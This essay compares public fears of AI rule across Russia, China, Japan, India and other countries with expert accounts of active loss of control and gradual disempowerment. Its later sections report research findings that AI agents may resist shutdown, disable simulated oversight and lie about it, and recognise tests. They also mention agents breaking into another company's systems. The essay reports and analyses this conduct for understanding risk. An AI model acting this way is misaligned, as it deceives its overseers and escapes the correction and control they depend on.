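| A "digital state" stores everyone's data and may introduce a social rating | 42.3% | 47.8% |
| AI decides when to use lethal weapons | 40.3% | 29.6% |
| AI makes it possible to watch every part of people's lives | 39.4% | 53.8% |
| AI escapes its creators' control | 30.7% | 34.3% |
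| Intelligent machines rebel and subdue humanity | 29.9% | 27.8% |

More people worried about corporations and states than about machines rebelling. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since the scenario about corporations and states also mentions weapons research and genetic engineering, which are extra reasons to worry. That scenario doesn't distinguish Russia from other countries, so a respondent could have been thinking of American companies or of the Kremlin.

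Many more people thought total surveillance was possible than were worried about it. Some may not mind being watched, and others may have been reluctant to tell a pollster that they were worried.

That reluctance could also explain a result from VCIOM, a state-owned pollster that telephoned 1,600 Russians in August 2025. They were more concerned about excessive data collection by companies than by state agencies, according to TASS's *Study reveals top five digital fears of Russians*. Russians may trust the state more than companies with their data, but it is also risky to tell a state-owned pollster over the phone that you fear the state. An uprising of machines seemed distant to the respondents, but AI that evaluates people by their behaviour and emotions worried them significantly.

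Such fears can be justified in Russia. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel, identified him and arrested him a few days later, apparently with the help of facial recognition. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. OSW's *The Great Russian Firewall* describes increasingly effective internet censorship since the invasion of Ukraine, with regular shutdowns in 2024 and 2025. People who fear the state's use of AI therefore have good reason not to say so on Telegram or the Russian social network VK.

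### Who should make decisions

In November 2026 the pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 people whether fears of AI getting out of human control were justified or exaggerated. About 60% called them justified, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ*. That is almost twice the share who said in the 2025 survey that they were worried about AI escaping its creators' control.

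The two questions differ, though, because a person can think a fear is justified without feeling it. Also, 41% of respondents chose only "rather justified". Opinion may also have changed during 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Age matters too, since 68% of people over 60 considered the fears justified, compared with 49% of those under 30, and the earlier survey left out everyone over 65.

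Russians are firmer about what AI should be allowed to do. In a VCIOM internet poll from May 2026, 59% opposed using AI in decisions about governing the country, and 73% opposed letting it advise people on matters of faith, according to Kommersant's *ВЦИОМ: большинство россиян переживают об утрате навыков из-за ИИ* (2026). Americans were just as opposed to AI in government (60%), even though they were twice as likely as Russians to be mainly concerned about AI. So low general concern about AI doesn't mean that people would accept being ruled by it.

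Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that develops its own AI, and the media group Rambler&Co surveyed more than 2,000 Russian internet users about using AI in important matters such as medicine and finance. According to CNews' *80% россиян считают, что ИИ должен советовать человеку* (2026), 80% wanted AI to help people without deciding for them, and only 2% would let a proven system decide by itself. When asked what would make them trust AI more, 37% chose being able to turn to a human specialist at any time.

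### Official warnings about a "digital concentration camp"

Russian officials and their allies talk openly about AI rule. At the Valdai forum on 1 October 2026, Vladimir Putin warned that algorithms "configured by someone" could strip people of their individuality, and that this might lead to "digital totalitarianism". SecurityLab's *Тупиковый, мрачный и антигуманный* (2026) points out that in April he had ordered a plan to bring AI into all the main areas of Russian life, including government, by 2030. He had also insisted that regulation must not slow the technology down.

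Some of these warnings are religious. Valery Fadeev, who heads the president's human rights council, warned that the Last Judgment would begin with people quietly turning into objects of management, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *"Главная угроза эпохи - расчеловечивание"* (2026). Konstantin Malofeev, the businessman who founded the Orthodox television channel Tsargrad, rejected what he called the religion of Silicon Valley. He said its promises to save the planet conceal "technofascism" and a "digital concentration camp", according to Lenta.ru's *Малофеев предупредил о риске технофашизма и цифрового концлагеря* (2026).

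Ordinary Russians use the phrase "digital concentration camp" too, and the Higher School of Economics and Romir made it a separate category in 2024, covering 1.5% of messages. The phrase is useful under censorship because speakers needn't name who runs the camp. Malofeev clearly means Californian companies, while someone who repeats the phrase in a Telegram comment may mean the cameras in the Moscow metro. In 2025 the researchers renamed the category "control over private life" and reported 4.2 times as many publications. The new name is broader, which may explain some of the growth.

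A split-sample survey could show whom people have in mind. Researchers would randomly divide respondents into three groups and ask each how worried they were about AI making important decisions for society. The first group would read that nobody controlled the AI, the second that a foreign company did, and the third that their own government did. If the third group was the most worried, their own government would be the main source of the fear. Nigerians and Brazilians could probably answer all three versions fairly freely. In Russia and Iran many people would hesitate over the third, so low worry about their own government would be hard to interpret.

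## Stories of a society ruled by AI, and whether culture explains them

In many popular stories about AI rule, the machine makes the decisions itself, with no company or government controlling it. Four plots recur in online discussion outside the West. In the first, machines rebel against people. In the second, people ask machines to govern because machines seem fairer than officials. In the third, humans are a brief stage before machine life, and in the fourth, people rely on AI until they stop deciding anything. There is little evidence of how common each plot is, apart from the Russian counts of messages about an uprising.

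### A robot that led other robots away

In November 2024 a video of a small robot named Erbai spread on Douyin and then abroad. The video, security footage from a showroom in Shanghai, shows Erbai rolling up to larger robots at night and asking whether they are working overtime. One replies that it never gets off work and has no home. Erbai invites it home, and a dozen robots follow Erbai out.

Some viewers laughed because the robots talked like exhausted office workers. Others were alarmed that one robot could apparently persuade other robots to leave their owner, and foreign news sites ran headlines about a robot "kidnapping" others.

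Erbai's manufacturer, a company in Hangzhou, then explained that it had arranged a test with the owner of the larger robots. Its engineers had programmed commands such as "go home" in advance. The company said part of the conversation was unscripted, which outsiders can't check. The explanation ruled out a rebellion but left a smaller worry, because a machine that can give orders to another company's machines is a security problem.

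At a festival in China in February 2025, a humanoid robot made by Unitree lurched towards spectators behind a barrier, and staff pulled it back. Many people who shared a clip of the incident described it as an attack. The organisers called it a robot failure, and the movement looks much like a stumble. A viewer who finds the clip frightening isn't necessarily afraid of AI rule, since a heavy machine can injure someone when it malfunctions. Comments such as "the uprising has begun" are also often jokes.

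### Fairer rulers, silicon successors and dependent humans

In April 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promising that AI would make fair and balanced policy. Pictures of his campaign posters, which showed a silver robot, circulated on Twitter. He lost heavily, with about 4,000 votes. Matsuda would have held the office himself, so voters were deciding whether to elect a man who promised to follow software.

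The idea of AI rule found more support in a survey than it does in stories. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked people in 11 countries whether they supported giving some seats in parliament to an algorithm. Three-quarters of Chinese respondents and about half of Europeans did, while 60% of Americans were opposed. Chinese citizens don't choose their national legislators in competitive elections, so they would have less to lose by replacing some of them. People who like stories about AI rule see it as an improvement, and sentiment analysis would probably label their posts as positive.

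The plot about machine life draws heavily on a comparison made by Elon Musk. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the short program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Musk repeated the comparison at a conference in Shanghai in 2019, and Chinese users have since shared it on Weibo and Zhihu. They often describe it as "silicon-based" life replacing "carbon-based" life, because computer chips contain silicon and living bodies consist largely of carbon compounds.

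Some who write this way are frightened, but others see replacement as a natural step in evolution or jokingly call themselves "carbon-based". The popularity of Musk's line also makes it harder to claim that Chinese people discuss AI purely within their own tradition.

Dependence on AI is easier to observe. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Xiaohongshu users began sharing prompts that made the chatbot tell fortunes. That March, MIT Technology Review reported that people were asking it about their careers and relationships. Someone who changes jobs on a chatbot's advice has handed over a decision, although earlier generations took the same questions to human fortune-tellers.

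Most of these users seem worried about their own future rather than about the machine. Fear of dependence may be more common among people who watch others do this. That fear was the most common one in the Russian survey by MWS AI, and it is close to what experts call passive loss of control.

### MOSS and other machines in fiction

China's best-known fictional AI is MOSS, the computer in the *Wandering Earth* films, in which people use giant engines to push the planet away from a dying sun. In the first film (2019), MOSS runs a space station. When the Earth seems doomed, it follows a plan to abandon the planet and save the station, which carries seeds and human embryos. An astronaut disobeys MOSS and destroys it, and MOSS remarks that expecting humans to stay rational is a luxury. Chinese internet users still quote the line.

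*The Wandering Earth 2* reached Chinese cinemas in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT was released. In the film, people come to depend on the predecessor of MOSS, an AI, to run the engines, and a scene during the credits reveals that MOSS helped cause several earlier disasters. MOSS considers people unreliable but does not hate them, and it acts on its own calculations. The film therefore combines the plots of rebellion, dependence and government by a more rational machine.

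People can know a frightening story about a technology without fearing it. In February 2023, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai released a chatbot named MOSS, after the computer in the film. So many people tried it that the servers failed within hours.

Hollywood's *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* show machines at war with humanity, and writers often contrast them with gentler Japanese stories. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) begins with *Sayonara*, a 2015 Japanese film in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman after a nuclear disaster. An American critic called it dreary, and American audiences were astonished that the robots could be more sensitive than the people.

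But Japan has also produced *Psycho-Pass*, a 2012 anime series in which a system scans people's minds, chooses their jobs and identifies future criminals. The system turns out to consist of human brains, so people were in charge. In the Tamil film *Enthiran* (2010), an Indian scientist gives his robot feelings, and it turns violent after a rival tampers with it. By choosing which stories to cite, someone can argue that a country imagines AI as a friend or as an enemy.

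*Imagining AI* (2023), a collection edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, covers a much wider range. The publisher's description in CommBox's *Imagining AI* mentions sources from ancient philosophy to policy documents. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the collection came out of Global AI Narratives, a research project that ran from 2018 to 2022 with funding from part of DeepMind and others.

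Several chapters discuss themes that Hollywood rarely uses. Rachel Adams writes about AI and the ogbanje, a spirit child in Igbo belief who dies and is born again. Anton Pervushin compares the evil robot with the funny robot in Soviet science fiction. Abeba Birhane writes about the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa, in which foreign technology companies are the rulers. These chapters show what writers and artists have imagined, but not how many Nigerians or Russians think about AI in the same way.

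### The cultural argument

People in China and Japan often report less fear of AI than Americans do, and many writers explain this by culture. Their argument has three steps:

1. Some traditions draw no sharp line between people and things.
2. People raised in these traditions want connection with AI more than control of it.
3. They therefore fear it less.

The conclusion also assumes that people fear AI largely because they want to control it. This is plausible, since someone who expects to be in charge has more reason to worry about losing control. But a pilot can insist on controlling a plane without fearing it, and a person who wants a close relationship with a chatbot may fear that it will manipulate them.

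The claim about traditions has some support in Japan. Anthropology News describes funeral services at a temple in Chiba prefecture for AIBO, Sony's robot dogs. Ge and colleagues quote Kohei Ogawa, who says of Japan that "we can always see a deity inside an object". They also mention that Americans held a funeral for a Mars rover at NASA, so mourning machines is evidently not unique to Japan. Some of the traditions they cite as connecting people with things, such as those of the Cree and the Lakota, are North American.

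Japanese attitudes to robots are less uniform than these examples suggest. Officials and engineers imagine people living in harmony with robots, but the anthropologist Daniel White notes in an interview for CaMP Anthropology that some people in Japan find this creepy. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at a robot that looks almost human. *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West* (White and Katsuno, 2022) describes how engineers build cultural assumptions about emotion into their machines. A lovable robot is therefore better evidence of what its designers believe, or think will sell, than of what the public feels.

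Cultural explanations of Chinese attitudes to AI usually rely on philosophy. Song, in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, argues that aspects of Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why some Chinese philosophers are less alarmed about AI than Western ones. A workshop report by the Berggruen Institute, whose China Center Song directs, maintains that Confucianism and Daoism still shape China despite 150 years of imported ideas.

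Big Think objects that early followers of these schools often criticised machines. In the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*, for example, an old gardener carries water in a jar rather than use a labour-saving device, because he believes that people who rely on machines develop machine-like hearts. Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations* describes how stories of self-driving carriages and mechanical spy birds provoked worries about destruction beyond human control more than 2,000 years ago. If surveys had found that Chinese people feared AI, a writer could have used the same classics to explain that fear.

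### Do people want connection more than control?

Ge and colleagues tested this part of the argument with two online surveys. In a pilot, they asked 373 people to choose a picture of the ideal relationship between a person and their environment. Scores ran from 1 (the environment strongly influences the person) to 7 (the person strongly influences the environment). European Americans averaged 4.47, African Americans 4.20 and Chinese participants 3.62.

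The main survey had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one of six imaginary AI systems, such as one that manages a home or one that monitors endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control the AI and to feel connected with it, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("extremely important"). They also chose the description that better fit their ideal AI from each of nine pairs. The percentages below are calculated from the average scores that Ge and colleagues published.

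| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of controlling AI | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connecting with AI | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Prefer AI that has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Prefer AI that has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Prefer AI that interacts on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

Chinese participants wanted much more connection than European Americans did. They also rated control almost as highly as connection, and with 116 people, the gap of 0.09 is too small to show that they wanted connection more. Cultural group accounted for 17% of the variation in how much people valued connection, but only 5% for control.

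African American participants in the study valued connection more than European Americans did, even though both groups live under the same government and see much of the same news. This suggests that national conditions are not the whole explanation. However, the two groups didn't differ significantly on control.

The Chinese participants were younger than the European Americans and more often men (70% versus 46%). A third of those recruited in China failed the attention checks. The main differences remained when Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI, and including the inattentive participants didn't change the results. The two groups may still have differed in ways that nobody measured, such as how much they feared for their jobs.

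The study has two larger gaps. Ge and colleagues asked one set of people about the ideal relationship with the environment and another set about AI, so they can't show that the same people who feel close to their surroundings also want connection with machines. They also didn't ask anyone about fear, and none of their six imaginary systems governed a country or judged a crime.

Researchers could fill both gaps by asking the same people in one country all three questions. If the cultural argument is right, Japanese people who see spirits in objects should want more connection with AI than other Japanese people, and fear it less. Because everyone compared would live in Japan, differences between countries in income, news and government couldn't explain the result.

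### Fears in 20 countries

The best direct evidence about fear comes from *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026). The study surveyed 10,000 people, 500 in each country, matched to the population by age and gender. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how afraid they were of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Judges and managers have power over other people, so the answers about those two roles come closer to measuring fear of AI rule than answers to the Ipsos question about products and services.

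Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States (above 64) and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China (below 53). The results for Japan, China and the United States fit the cultural argument, but the others don't fit it well. Saudi Arabia and Turkey are both mainly Muslim, yet they are at opposite ends of the range.

Dong and colleagues also checked whether fear in each country was related to measures of its culture and economy, including individualism, religiosity and GDP. They found no significant correlation for any of the six occupations. Individualism is the most relevant measure because Ge and colleagues built their theory on a similar idea, that of a person as separate from their surroundings. But with only 20 countries, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect. The same caution applies to GDP, especially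 since Morning Consult's *Gauging Global Consumers' Fear About Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that people in developed countries generally consider AI more of a threat.

Dong and colleagues propose a different explanation, that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the qualities the job needs. Participants rated how much each occupation requires eight traits, such as warmth, fairness and intelligence, and how much of each trait AI could show at its full potential. For example, if someone thinks a doctor needs 80 points of sincerity and AI could reach 60, sincerity is a mismatch. Intelligence is a match if the same person thinks a doctor needs 85 points and AI could reach 95.

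Each additional match was associated with about one point less fear. The number of matches explained 40% of the variation in each country's average fear of each occupation, but only 0.4% of the variation between individual answers, so it tells us almost nothing about any particular person. The expected relationship didn't appear in China, Japan or Turkey, the three least fearful countries. Dong and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because a few exceptions are likely by chance among 20 countries.

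People in all 20 countries feared AI judges the most or second most. They feared them more than the missing traits would predict, possibly because a judge can take away someone's freedom. This fear also counts against the plot in which people welcome machines as fairer than officials. People who dislike politicians may like the idea of giving an algorithm a seat in parliament but still be frightened of one deciding their own case.

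Most participants also overestimated how afraid other people in their country were. Videos of rebellious robots could contribute to this, because viewers see comments from people who are alarmed and none from those who scrolled past.

### Germany and China

In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 52 people from Germany and 60 from China about 71 things that AI might do within ten years. Some of these closely match the plots of stories about machine rule. Participants rated the personal risk of each from −100 (no risk) to +100 (high risk), and its overall value from −100 (very negative) to +100 (very positive).

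| In ten years, AI ... | Risk, China | Risk, Germany | Value, China | Value, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| considers humans as a threat | 6 | 41 | 2 | −70 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 7 | 70 | −4 | −67 |
| makes political decisions | 21 | 59 | 13 | −41 |
| administers justice in legal matters | 0 | 52 | 29 | −55 |
| makes society lazy | 0 | 33 | 19 | −33 |
| destroys humanity | 14 | −21 | −5 | −38 |

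Too few people rated each statement to conclude that Chinese participants are almost indifferent to losing control of AI, as their ratings suggest at first sight. Each person rated only 15 statements, so on average about 13 Chinese and 11 German participants rated each one. The German ratings show how unreliable such small samples are. On average, the Germans rated AI that destroys humanity as fairly safe, at −21, and AI that increases social justice as very risky, at 83.

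The averages across all 71 statements are more dependable. The Chinese participants saw less risk than the other group (4 against 18) and much more value (20 against −12). These averages still describe a narrow group, because the researchers recruited through their own social networks and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey to friends, colleagues and relatives. Most participants in both groups were young and highly educated.

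Participants also completed a standard questionnaire on general attitudes to AI, and the two groups barely differed. The Chinese group scored 4.34 on positive attitudes and the German group 4.32. The Chinese group scored slightly lower on negative attitudes, but the difference was not quite significant. The contrast between the countries therefore depends a lot on whether researchers ask about AI in general or about particular futures.

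Two other studies that Brauner and colleagues summarise are stronger evidence against the cultural argument. Sindermann and colleagues (2022) found that Chinese participants accepted AI more than Germans did but did not fear it less. If so, acceptance and fear are partly separate, and a culture could encourage acceptance without reducing fear. A 20-country survey by S. Wang (2025) included measures of national culture but found that gender, age and education mainly explained how people saw AI.

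### India and Japan

India is the hardest case for the argument to explain. Many Hindus bless their tools, vehicles and even computers during the festival of Ayudha Puja, so the claim about people and things seems to fit India at least as well as Japan. Yet Indians were among the most fearful respondents in Dong and colleagues' survey. Defenders could reply that Indian and Japanese traditions differ in some other important way, but they would have to say which difference matters before looking at the survey results.

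The sharp rise in nervousness that Ipsos recorded in India within a year is another problem for the cultural explanation, if opinion really changed. A religious tradition thousands of years old doesn't change that quickly, so something more recent must have caused the increase, although culture might affect how Indians react to news about AI.

In Ipsos surveys, the Japanese are neither very nervous nor very excited about AI. Their low level of fear fits the cultural argument, but their low level of excitement doesn't, because people who feel connected with machines should presumably look forward to having more of them, as many Chinese respondents seem to. The low level of fear may partly reflect a lack of interest. According to a 2025 Japanese government white paper, about 27% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 81% in China.

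How people use rating scales may also affect the results. Survey researchers have often found that Japanese respondents prefer answers near the middle. On Dong and colleagues' scale from 0 to 100, a person who avoids strong answers would score around 50, which is only slightly below the average in Japan's group of least fearful countries and well below India's. Comparing how each country ranks the six occupations avoids this problem. In that comparison, people in Japan fear an AI judge most or second most, as people do everywhere else.

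## How popular fears compare with expert concern about loss of control

Most researchers who fear losing control of AI do not expect machines to hate people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A chatbot that threatens a user falls far short of this, because its developer can still correct it or switch it off.

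### Active and passive loss of control

In active loss of control, AI systems act in ways that undermine human control. For this to happen, the systems must be able to undermine control, for example by deceiving the people who monitor them, and they must tend to use that ability. People must also have deployed them where they have the opportunity, such as in a power grid or a network of cloud servers.

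The tendency can arise by accident, though it is hard to imagine without a villain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach that location, which looked the same as collecting the coin until the researchers moved it.

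A much more capable agent with the wrong goal could be dangerous. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that staying switched on, gathering resources and avoiding interference help with almost any goal. Such an agent might resist shutdown without any ill will, because shutdown would keep it from its goal. Someone could also deliberately build an AI to escape control, but researchers have paid more attention to accidental loss of control.

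In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions to AI and then don't properly oversee them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the AI's decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast to check properly, or people may have no incentive to check them.

Suppose a bank lets software recommend which loans to grant. At first, loan officers study each recommendation. The software is usually right, so they start approving most of them at a glance, and the bank hires fewer officers. After some years, nobody there has much practice in judging a loan without the software, so the officers can still reject a recommendation but no longer know when they should. Other banks have made the same change, so going back to slower human judgement would mean losing customers.

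Researchers have observed some of these steps separately. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by about 6% after three months of working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites a more serious case from a war, in which officers approved an AI system's proposed targets in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic. People relied too much on AI in these cases but did not lose control of their society, since a hospital or an army could still change its procedures.

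### How losing work could lead to losing control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) connects the loss of work with the loss of control. It argues that AI could leave humanity powerless even if the technology improves slowly and no system rebels.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, taxes and cooperation, so they can't neglect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the deliberate steering, though it is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

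AI could gradually weaken the economy's dependence on people. A company that replaces staff with AI can produce more cheaply, so its competitors have to do the same. Workers' share of national income, which has been around 60% in the United States for over a century, then falls. Workers have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what workers want. People and employers may also invest less in skills that AI might soon have, which makes the next group of workers easier to replace.

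A government in such an economy would collect more of its tax from AI profits and less from workers. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to a "rentier state", which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and has less need to listen to its citizens. They contrast this with South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments had to invest in education. They believe this helped turn both into democracies after two generations.

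Governments also need police officers and soldiers, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. AI that did their work might never refuse, and it could help the authorities predict and stop protests. Companies that profit from AI could spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which would help them replace still more people.

In the milder outcome, people live comfortably, perhaps on payments from the state, but have little say in what the economy produces or how the state governs them. In the worst outcome, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many can't afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from people losing their jobs to being unable to pay for basic needs.

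After public anger, officials in China told delivery platforms to loosen riders' time limits and took job losses more seriously. Kulveit and colleagues note that even autocratic governments need some popular support or acquiescence. If machines delivered the meals and policed the streets, officials would have less reason to care whether riders were angry.

The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so income that doesn't depend on citizens' work may do less damage where strong institutions already exist.

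### The main objection

Critics reply that people would keep their power if AI reliably did what they wanted. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper, argues that handing decisions to such AI could increase people's effective control, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. It also suggests that society could deal with gradual problems as they emerge, whereas a sudden takeover might leave no time to react. For example, people could tax AI companies, own shares in them, or ask AI advisers to warn them when human influence is shrinking.

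Kulveit and colleagues argue that it isn't enough for each AI to follow its designers' intentions. AIs could faithfully serve the companies and ministries that use them without serving the public. Anyone who kept more people in charge would eventually lose out to competitors who didn't. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in such scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. There is already some opposition in Asia. Chinese courts have ruled against employers who replaced workers with AI, and call-centre workers in the Philippines have threatened a national stoppage. But these workers have leverage because companies and governments still need them. The two sides mainly disagree about whether people would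 resist while they still have that leverage.

Strong institutions could protect people for longer. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a mathematical model of bargaining between people and a more capable AI. In the model, laws protect people only if those laws still bind the stronger side after people lose their leverage. If a small group controls the AI, what everyone else gets depends on how much that group cares about them.

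The objection is weaker for countries where many people work for foreign companies. A call-centre agent in Manila who loses her job to an American company's AI is unlikely to own shares in that company, and her government may struggle to tax it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that AI could make companies less inclined to send such work abroad, which would close off a common route to development. Some countries could therefore lose influence long before humanity as a whole does.

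### Where popular and expert accounts match and differ

The table compares the best-known popular story, a machine uprising, with active loss of control and with gradual disempowerment, a passive form.

| | Machine uprising | Active loss of control | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Robots or a computer with a will of its own | AI systems with goals that nobody intended, or that someone gave them on purpose | Companies, governments and individuals who hand over work and decisions |
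| By what path? | Machines attack or subdue people | Systems evade oversight and resist shutdown | Institutions need people less and heed them less |
| Is malice needed? | Usually | No | No |
| Is consciousness needed? | Stories usually imply it | No | No |
| How soon? | Stories often leave this open | Estimates range from very soon to never | Gradually, with no agreed date |
| What would help? | Destroying the machines or switching them off | Better training, testing and monitoring, and limits on what AI systems can access | Measuring and protecting people's influence, though nobody has a full plan |

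Popular fears are closest to expert ones when they concern dependence on AI, which can lead to passive loss of control. People also share experts' concern about being pushed out of decisions. For example, many people fear AI judges, and Kulveit and colleagues include AI's possible role in court decisions among the ways people could lose influence over the state.

The fear of being replaced only partly matches the expert accounts. A programmer who expects to lose her job doesn't necessarily think that companies and governments will stop needing people. Fear of becoming obsolete may speed up gradual disempowerment, because it pushes people to adopt AI before others do.

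The biggest difference is that popular stories often feature conscious, hostile machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines dangerous abilities only by what a system produces and the effects of its output. For example, it counts behaviour as deception if it systematically gives people false beliefs, whether or not the system experiences anything. Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* explains to a general audience that so-called doomers don't usually expect the *Terminator* films to come true. It describes a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine, told to make as many paper clips as possible, turns everything, including people, into paper clips.

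People who look for hostility in AI may overestimate some dangers and miss others. A small robot that invites other robots to go home with it may alarm them, while a dull program with access to a payment system doesn't. But experts and the public sometimes use similar images. Yi Zeng, a prominent Chinese AI scientist, has said that a superintelligence would see humans as humans see ants.

### What AI researchers believe

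Many AI researchers are both hopeful and worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. About 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

Even experts' estimates depend on the wording of the question. The median answer was 5% when researchers were asked about AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, but 10% when the question specified that this happened because people could not control AI. The second outcome is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. Different researchers answered each version, so the mismatch doesn't mean that any individual was inconsistent, but the numbers are clearly rough impressions.

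*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad outlooks. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The experts least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to seek them out.

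Newer surveys cover different questions. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years at 10% without more safeguards. The experts counted over a million deaths or over $100 billion in financial losses as catastrophic. A large cyberattack by criminals using AI could cross the financial threshold without any loss of control, so this figure is weak evidence about the risk of extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems.

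Some of the strongest warnings come from people who build AI or study its dangers. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. These people know the technology well, but people who already believed AI was dangerous were probably more likely to choose this work.

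Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes two sceptics. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks an AI-designed virus would probably fail because every step of making it has to go right. This is a good argument against that route to extinction, but it doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning evidence could prove them wrong.

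Researchers can't safely test an extinction scenario, but they can test AI systems for the abilities and tendencies it would require. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight such properties. Three of them separately rated whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the property fully, and would probably apply outside the laboratory. They concluded that the evidence makes active loss of control "weakly plausible". They were judging the quality of the evidence, not estimating how likely the event is.

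Deception had the broadest evidence, with seven assessments, but many of the experiments used artificial situations. In one type of test, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Such an instruction makes it hard to know what a model would do in ordinary use.

Experts also disagree about whether AI systems can tell when someone is testing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models now regularly identify tests, while a review by Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned slightly against this. The difference may come partly from timing, since the review covers systems only up to mid-2025. Uuk and colleagues also worry that a model may simply repeat facts about itself from its training data. If models do recognise tests, their good behaviour in a laboratory is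 less reassuring.

### Chinese students, scientists and leaders

Students at two leading Chinese universities seem much less worried about AI ending humanity than some leading Chinese scientists are. For *Survey* (2024), Corvino and Li questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. When the students ranked possible causes of human extinction, misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Only 17% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, and 64% disagreed.

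American adults also put AI last in a similar survey, so the ranking doesn't show that the students worried less than Americans. The students' answers about AI as a threat differ more from American ones. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. But the questions and age groups were different, so the real gap could be smaller or larger.

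Students still took existential risk seriously when comparing risks from AI alone. It received the second most first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy at about 27%. A student can think that AI is less likely than nuclear war to end humanity and still consider human extinction one of the worst things AI could cause. About 35% supported a six-month worldwide pause in developing large AI systems, while 43% opposed one, and 85% wanted the government to regulate AI.

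These students are among the most privileged in China, and they answered before the AI agents of 2026 existed. They also gave their WeChat IDs to be paid, which may have made some of them cautious. Yet surveillance topped their list of concerns, so evidently many of them felt able to name a sensitive worry.

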